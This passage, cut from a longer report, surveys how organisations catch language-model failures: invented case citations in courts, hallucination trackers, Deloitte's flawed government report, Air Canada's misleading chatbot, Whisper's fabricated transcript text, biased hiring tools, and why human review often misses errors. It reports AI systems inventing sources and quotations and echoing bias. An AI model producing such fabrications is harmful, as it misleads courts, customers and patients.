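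The experiment covers only yes-or-no decisions about Black and white applicants, and men and women. It doesn't show that the edit would correct a salary estimate or a judgment based on dialect. The edit is also meant to preserve general associations, such as that between nurses and women, so the model could still write stereotyped stories. The edit requires access to a model's internal activity, so an employer can apply it to an open model, but only the developer can apply it to a closed one.

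## How organisations meet these failures and check for them

Most organisations that use a language model can't change its training or its internal activity, so they have to catch errors in the text it produces or arrange their work so that the errors do little harm. The best public record of failures to do this comes from courts, because judges name the false citation, the person who filed it and the penalty in published decisions. Companies tend to fix such mistakes privately, so the public business cases are mostly ones that an outsider noticed.

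### Invented cases in court

In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury suit against an airline in New York, lawyers used ChatGPT for research because their legal research subscription gave them little access to federal decisions. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned these, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023. One of the judge's reasons was that they had stood by the false cases instead of correcting them. Asking a model for the full text of a case it has named doesn't show whether the case exists, because the model predicts text that fits what came before and will write an opinion to match the name.

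Three years later, lawyers on opposite sides of a single suit made the same mistake. Law360's *All Attys In Miss. Suit DQd For Back-To-Back-To-Back AI Flubs* describes the suit, *Withers v. Aberdeen*, as a lawyer's fee dispute with a Mississippi municipality. Out-of-state lawyers wrote the briefs and local lawyers signed and filed them, but neither group checked the citations. According to *A Pox On Everyone's House* (Embry, 2026), one of the drafters said she hadn't known that AI could hallucinate. But she had also put invented cases into other filings, including some in other courts after the judge had found the first ones. The drafter on the other side was a partner at a firm whose policy required lawyers to verify every citation.

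The judge removed all four lawyers from the case. Two lawyers were responsible for each brief and two opponents had good reason to look for mistakes, but it was the judge or her clerk who found the invented cases.

Judges' staff make the same error. In July 2025 a federal judge in Mississippi, Henry Wingate, blocked a state law on diversity programs with an order that listed 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record. Wingate later explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an assistant that searches the web, on an early draft, and that the draft had entered the public record without the usual review. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the replacement order still cited a case that does not exist. In October 2026 an appeals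 court canceled Wingate's later injunction against the law, partly because it thought he had misread Supreme Court precedent, and gave the case to another judge without imposing a sanction.

It isn't always clear whether AI caused an error. A prosecutor in England recorded the reasons for continuing a prosecution and referred three times to a 2024 decision called *R v J*, which does not exist. She told the High Court that she had meant *R v JTB*, a real decision from 2009. The judges called the explanation unsatisfactory but held that the false citation made no difference, because the issue was whether the legal principles in the record were wrong, whichever case she cited for them.

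*CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the court did not explain how the citation got into the record. The two names are similar enough that a person could have confused them without using a model, though a mistaken memory would not explain the wrong year very well. The same prosecution service had admitted in July to putting AI-generated cases before the High Court in an extradition appeal. LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026) reports that there were two such cases and that they were discovered before the hearing.

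### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, started the most widely used database of AI hallucinations in court in April 2025 to find out whether they were a real problem. It held 712 cases in December 2025 (Ochsner, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*), 1,455 in May 2026, and 2,334 by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

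Charlotin normally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. He makes exceptions for some decisions in which AI use was alleged and never confirmed, so the total is not a count of proven AI errors. It also leaves out false citations that no judge has written about.

The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in roughly the first half of the fourth, and largely credits better models and tools for the decline. Some of the decline probably appears only because he finds some cases late. The database grew by 879 cases between mid-May and late November, but the quarterly figures account for only about 700 from that period, assuming the second quarter's cases were spread evenly. The rest must be older cases that he added later. If so, the counts for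 the latest quarters will also grow as he finds more. The counts can't provide an error rate either, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI in each quarter.

Matthew Lee, a barrister who keeps a similar list for the United Kingdom, knew of two or three cases in February 2025 and expected better technology to solve the problem. By October 2026 the list had 100 entries, some only suspected or disputed. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) attributes 64% of the entries to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) suggests that both groups mostly use general chatbots.

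Charlotin concludes that "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." This is reasonable for courts, which handle millions of filings a year. Scientific papers contain far more invented references. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 references to works that don't exist. Moderators of preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of them. The invented references also showed a social bias, disproportionately crediting men and already prominent scholars.

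### Cases from business, news and medicine

Deloitte, a consulting firm, wrote a report of more than 200 pages for the Australian government, under a contract worth about A$440,000, on software that penalizes people on welfare. After the government published the report in 2025, Chris Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that don't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. One reference was to a book supposedly by a colleague of his, on a subject outside her field. Rudge knew her work well enough to find this absurd, but a reviewer who checked only the form of the reference would have seen a real professor and a plausible title.

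Deloitte repaid the last installment of its fee. A corrected version of the report disclosed that the firm had used GPT-4o, which the first version had not mentioned. The government department said that the findings and recommendations had not changed. If so, Deloitte had cited false references for conclusions it would have reached without them. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of*, describes a later case at another large firm, where a report about AI contained hallucinations.

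In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable in February 2024 for misleading a customer through its chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives after his grandmother died. It told him that he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal replied that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from an ordinary page or a chatbot, and that a customer has no reason to check one against the other. It awarded Moffatt C$812, including interest and fees.

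Moffatt's case against Air Canada is weak evidence about language models, because the airline never explained what kind of program its chatbot was. It is better evidence about who is liable, although the tribunal's decision does not bind other courts. Moffatt also had a screenshot of the conversation, and he might well have lost without it.

News organizations have tested assistants before relying on them. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judge about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Of all the answers, 31% had significant sourcing problems, such as crediting a claim to a broadcaster that had not made it, and 20% had major factual errors, including invented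 details and outdated facts. Some answers still named Francis as pope after his death.

The 45% figure includes missing or misleading attributions of true statements, so it is not a hallucination rate. The journalists were also judging how assistants treated their own employers' work, which may have made them strict. The study partly repeated an earlier one by the BBC alone, and in that comparison the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% in about half a year. The models in both rounds are now old.

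In medicine, *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) measured invented content in transcripts made by Whisper, an OpenAI program that turns speech into text. Whisper predicts each token from the sound and the tokens it has already written, so it may continue with plausible text when the sound carries little information. The researchers ran it on more than 13,000 short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses. Whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said appeared in 1.7% of the transcripts for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Nearly 40% of these inventions were potentially harmful, including one that turned a remark about a boy and an umbrella into a story about a killing.

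These recordings came from research interviews, not visits to a doctor, and a later version of Whisper did better on many of them. But The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that 30,000 clinicians were already using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla, which deleted the original recordings to protect patients' data. A doctor who read the tool's note a day later therefore had only their own memory to check it against.

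### Biased hiring software

Factual errors can be discovered one at a time, as Deloitte's were, but bias rarely is, because an applicant sees only their own rejection. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday, and every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, claiming that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

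Workday denies these allegations. In July 2024 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, let the main claims proceed on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers who use its software, but dismissed the claim that it discriminated on purpose. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminate. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period, so the number of possible claimants is very large.

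The case is not specifically about language models, but it matters to organisations that use them because it extends the question of liability in *Moffatt* from the company that uses a system to the company that sells it. If Mobley wins, both companies could be liable for the same biased decision. To prove the bias, he will need records of how the software treated many applicants. Measures such as the four-fifths rule are a starting point for analysing those records.

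### Checking the sources

The most thorough check for an invented citation is to open every cited source and read the relevant passage. This also catches real sources that don't support the claim, which many quicker checks miss. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an example from *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. The cases cited in a brief were real, but the defendants complained that it contained invented quotations and legal rules. The lawyer admitted to revising the brief with an AI tool and filed a correction the next day, which removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases. In another dispute, according to Masnick in *ai hallucinations*, lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation replaced a brief that cited fake cases with one that contained more fake cases.

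A program can do the first part of the work, checking whether the source exists. Automatic citation checkers compare each reference with an index of published works or court decisions. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recommends using them as well as finding and reading the case. Charlotin offers a checker that he built from the errors in his database. Yin's audit is the best evidence that such checks work on a large scale, since people could not have looked up its 111 million references by hand.

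Checkers also raise false alarms, because no index is complete. Suppose 10 of 10,000 references are invented, and a checker flags all 10 but also 1% of the real ones. It then flags about 110 references, of which only one in 11 is invented. A person still has to look at those 110, which is far less work than looking at 10,000. But staff who get used to false alarms may start to dismiss the correct ones too.

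There is little evidence that these checks reduce harm in practice. Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, searched four databases and selected 21 sources, of which 16 were reviews, conceptual papers or opinion pieces. Human oversight was among the most common recommendations, but none of the five empirical studies was designed to measure how many errors a human reviewer catches.

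### Deciding what to check

Nobody can check everything this carefully, so an organization has to decide where an error would cost enough to justify the work. Suppose that a share e of the answers contain an error, that a check catches a share c of those, that an uncaught error costs L, and that checking one answer costs k. The check is worth its cost when

e × c × L > k

If 3% of answers contain errors and a check catches 80% of them at a cost of $40 per answer, the check is worth paying for only when L, the loss from an uncaught error, exceeds $40 / (0.03 × 0.8), or about $1,670. A false citation in a court filing easily costs that much, but a bad suggestion for a presentation title does not. When an error would be very expensive and no check is reliable, it is sensible not to use the model at all.

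The formula requires an honest estimate of L, including the many losses that fall on people outside the organization. An organization that counts only its own losses will check too little. Moffatt had paid for the more expensive ticket before Air Canada lost anything, and a false sentence in a medical record puts the patient at more risk than the clinic.

Checking a random sample takes less work than checking every answer, but it only estimates the error rate and leaves most of the errors in place. If 1,000 answers contain 30 errors, a sample of 100 will include about 3 of them, and the other 27 will go out unchecked. The estimate is also rough. Even if a sample of 100 contains no errors, the true rate could be 3%, since a system with that rate would produce 100 correct answers in a row about 5% of the time. To rule out a rate above 0.3% with 95% confidence, the organisation would have to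 check about 1,000 answers and find no errors.

An organisation can't check well for bias without looking at many decisions together. A shortlist of five men may be fair, so someone who approves shortlists one at a time can't tell whether such lists come up too often. An employer can record outcomes by group and compare them, or submit matched applications that differ only in the name, as researchers do in audits.

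### Disclosure and named responsibility

Some rules require people to say that they used AI. Disclosure gives readers a reason to check, and it would have helped the Australian department that paid for Deloitte's report. But it doesn't correct errors, and it can easily become a standard sentence that readers skip. Florida's supreme court chose a stricter rule in May 2026. Whatever tool they used, people who file documents there must verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", and a disclaimer isn't enough.

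Organisations can also make one named person responsible for each document. Courts have always done this with signatures, but they differ on how much responsibility a signature carries. The local lawyers in *Withers* lost the case they were working on because they had signed what others wrote. A federal judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken the rules of conduct but fined only two. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third, who was local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors. The court in *Leiske* made the lawyer pay $2,500 personally but did not penalise the firm. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a lawyer in a Massachusetts case had to leave it and pay up to $10,000 toward the other side's costs because of false citations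 in three filings.

It is unclear whether penalties work. The number of cases rose for years after the widely reported fine in *Mata*, but so did the use of chatbots, and there might have been more cases without the fines. Penalties against lawyers also do little about people who represent themselves, who make up most of the British list. Charlotin attributes most of the recent decline to the technology.

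Policies and training have an equally mixed record. Brinsa writes that the lawyer in *Leiske* chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI and that the firm had trained more than 200 employees. One of the firms in *Withers* had a policy that would have prevented the error if the partner had followed it. Such cases don't show that policies usually fail, because a false citation that someone catches before filing never reaches a judge or a database.

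### Why human review is weaker than it looks

Nearly all of these procedures end with a person reading and approving the output, often with little evidence of whether it is correct. Steyvers and colleagues found that readers could hardly tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones by the text alone, and a professional with no time to open the sources faces much the same difficulty. In *Withers* and in Wingate's chambers, several people could have caught the errors, and each may have assumed that someone else had checked.

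Reviewers also tend to follow the output they are supposed to check. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates for 16 occupations from résumés of matched quality. Names and memberships indicated whether a candidate was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Some participants worked alone, and others saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was either neutral or biased toward one group to varying degrees.

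Without AI recommendations, or with neutral ones, people chose candidates of all groups at equal rates. When the recommendations favored a group, people favored it too, in up to 90% of cases. This happened whether the recommendations favored white candidates or others, so the participants' own prejudices alone do not explain it. Even the choices of participants who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant could shift.

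An employer who had these people review a biased system's recommendations would have had a person decide on every application, with almost as much bias as before. The participants had no real job to fill and faced no consequences for a bad choice, and they may have seen no reason to disagree with the system when the candidates were equally good. A manager who will have to work with the new employee may check more carefully, but a recruiter with hundreds of applications has less time for each than a participant in an experiment.

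Experts with a real skill are affected as well. For *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Here is how often the radiologists gave the correct rating:

| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
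| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a great deal, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right. The suggestions were about images rather than text, and part of the difference could be due to how hard the particular images were.

Better models may make this problem worse, because people are bad at finding things that rarely occur. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. Someone who has approved 200 correct answers in a row will probably read the next one less carefully, though the effect may well differ in size for text.

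A small calculation shows what this can do. A company has people review 1,000 answers, then switches to a model that makes half as many errors:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with errors | 30 (3%) | 15 (1.5%) |
| Share of errors that reviewers catch | 80% | 50% |
| Errors caught | 24 | 7 or 8 |
| Errors that get through | 6 | 7 or 8 |

Although the model has improved, slightly more errors reach customers. The company benefits only if its reviewers still catch more than 60% of the errors. The drop from 80% to 50% is an assumption, and it is larger than the drop Wolfe and colleagues measured, from 93% to 70%. With their figures, about 2 of the old model's errors would reach customers, and between 4 and 5 of the new model's. But the targets in their study went from appearing in one of every two pictures to one in a hundred, a much bigger change than from 3% to 1.5%, so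 a company that halves its error rate might see hardly any loss of attention.

A second reviewer helps less than one would hope. If two people each caught 80% of the errors independently, only about 1 of the 30 would get through. But the errors the first person misses are usually the hard ones, and the second person may relax because someone has already looked.

One way to make review more useful is to have reviewers decide for themselves before they see the model's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. These methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations from the AI did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, which may be why few products work this way. Taking an Implicit Association Test first also helped in the hiring experiment,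 where people who did so were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job.

An organization can also measure how well its reviewers catch errors. It adds a few answers with known errors to their normal work, without telling them which, and counts how many they find. If they find 10 of 20, their catch rate is probably around 50%, though with so few errors it could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. If they also found 8 real errors in the same batch, there were probably about 16 in total, so they missed about 8. The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. Misspelled names are easy to plant and to find, but it takes a lawyer to plant or notice a real case that doesn't support the claim it is cited for. The organization also has to remove the planted errors before it sends the documents out.
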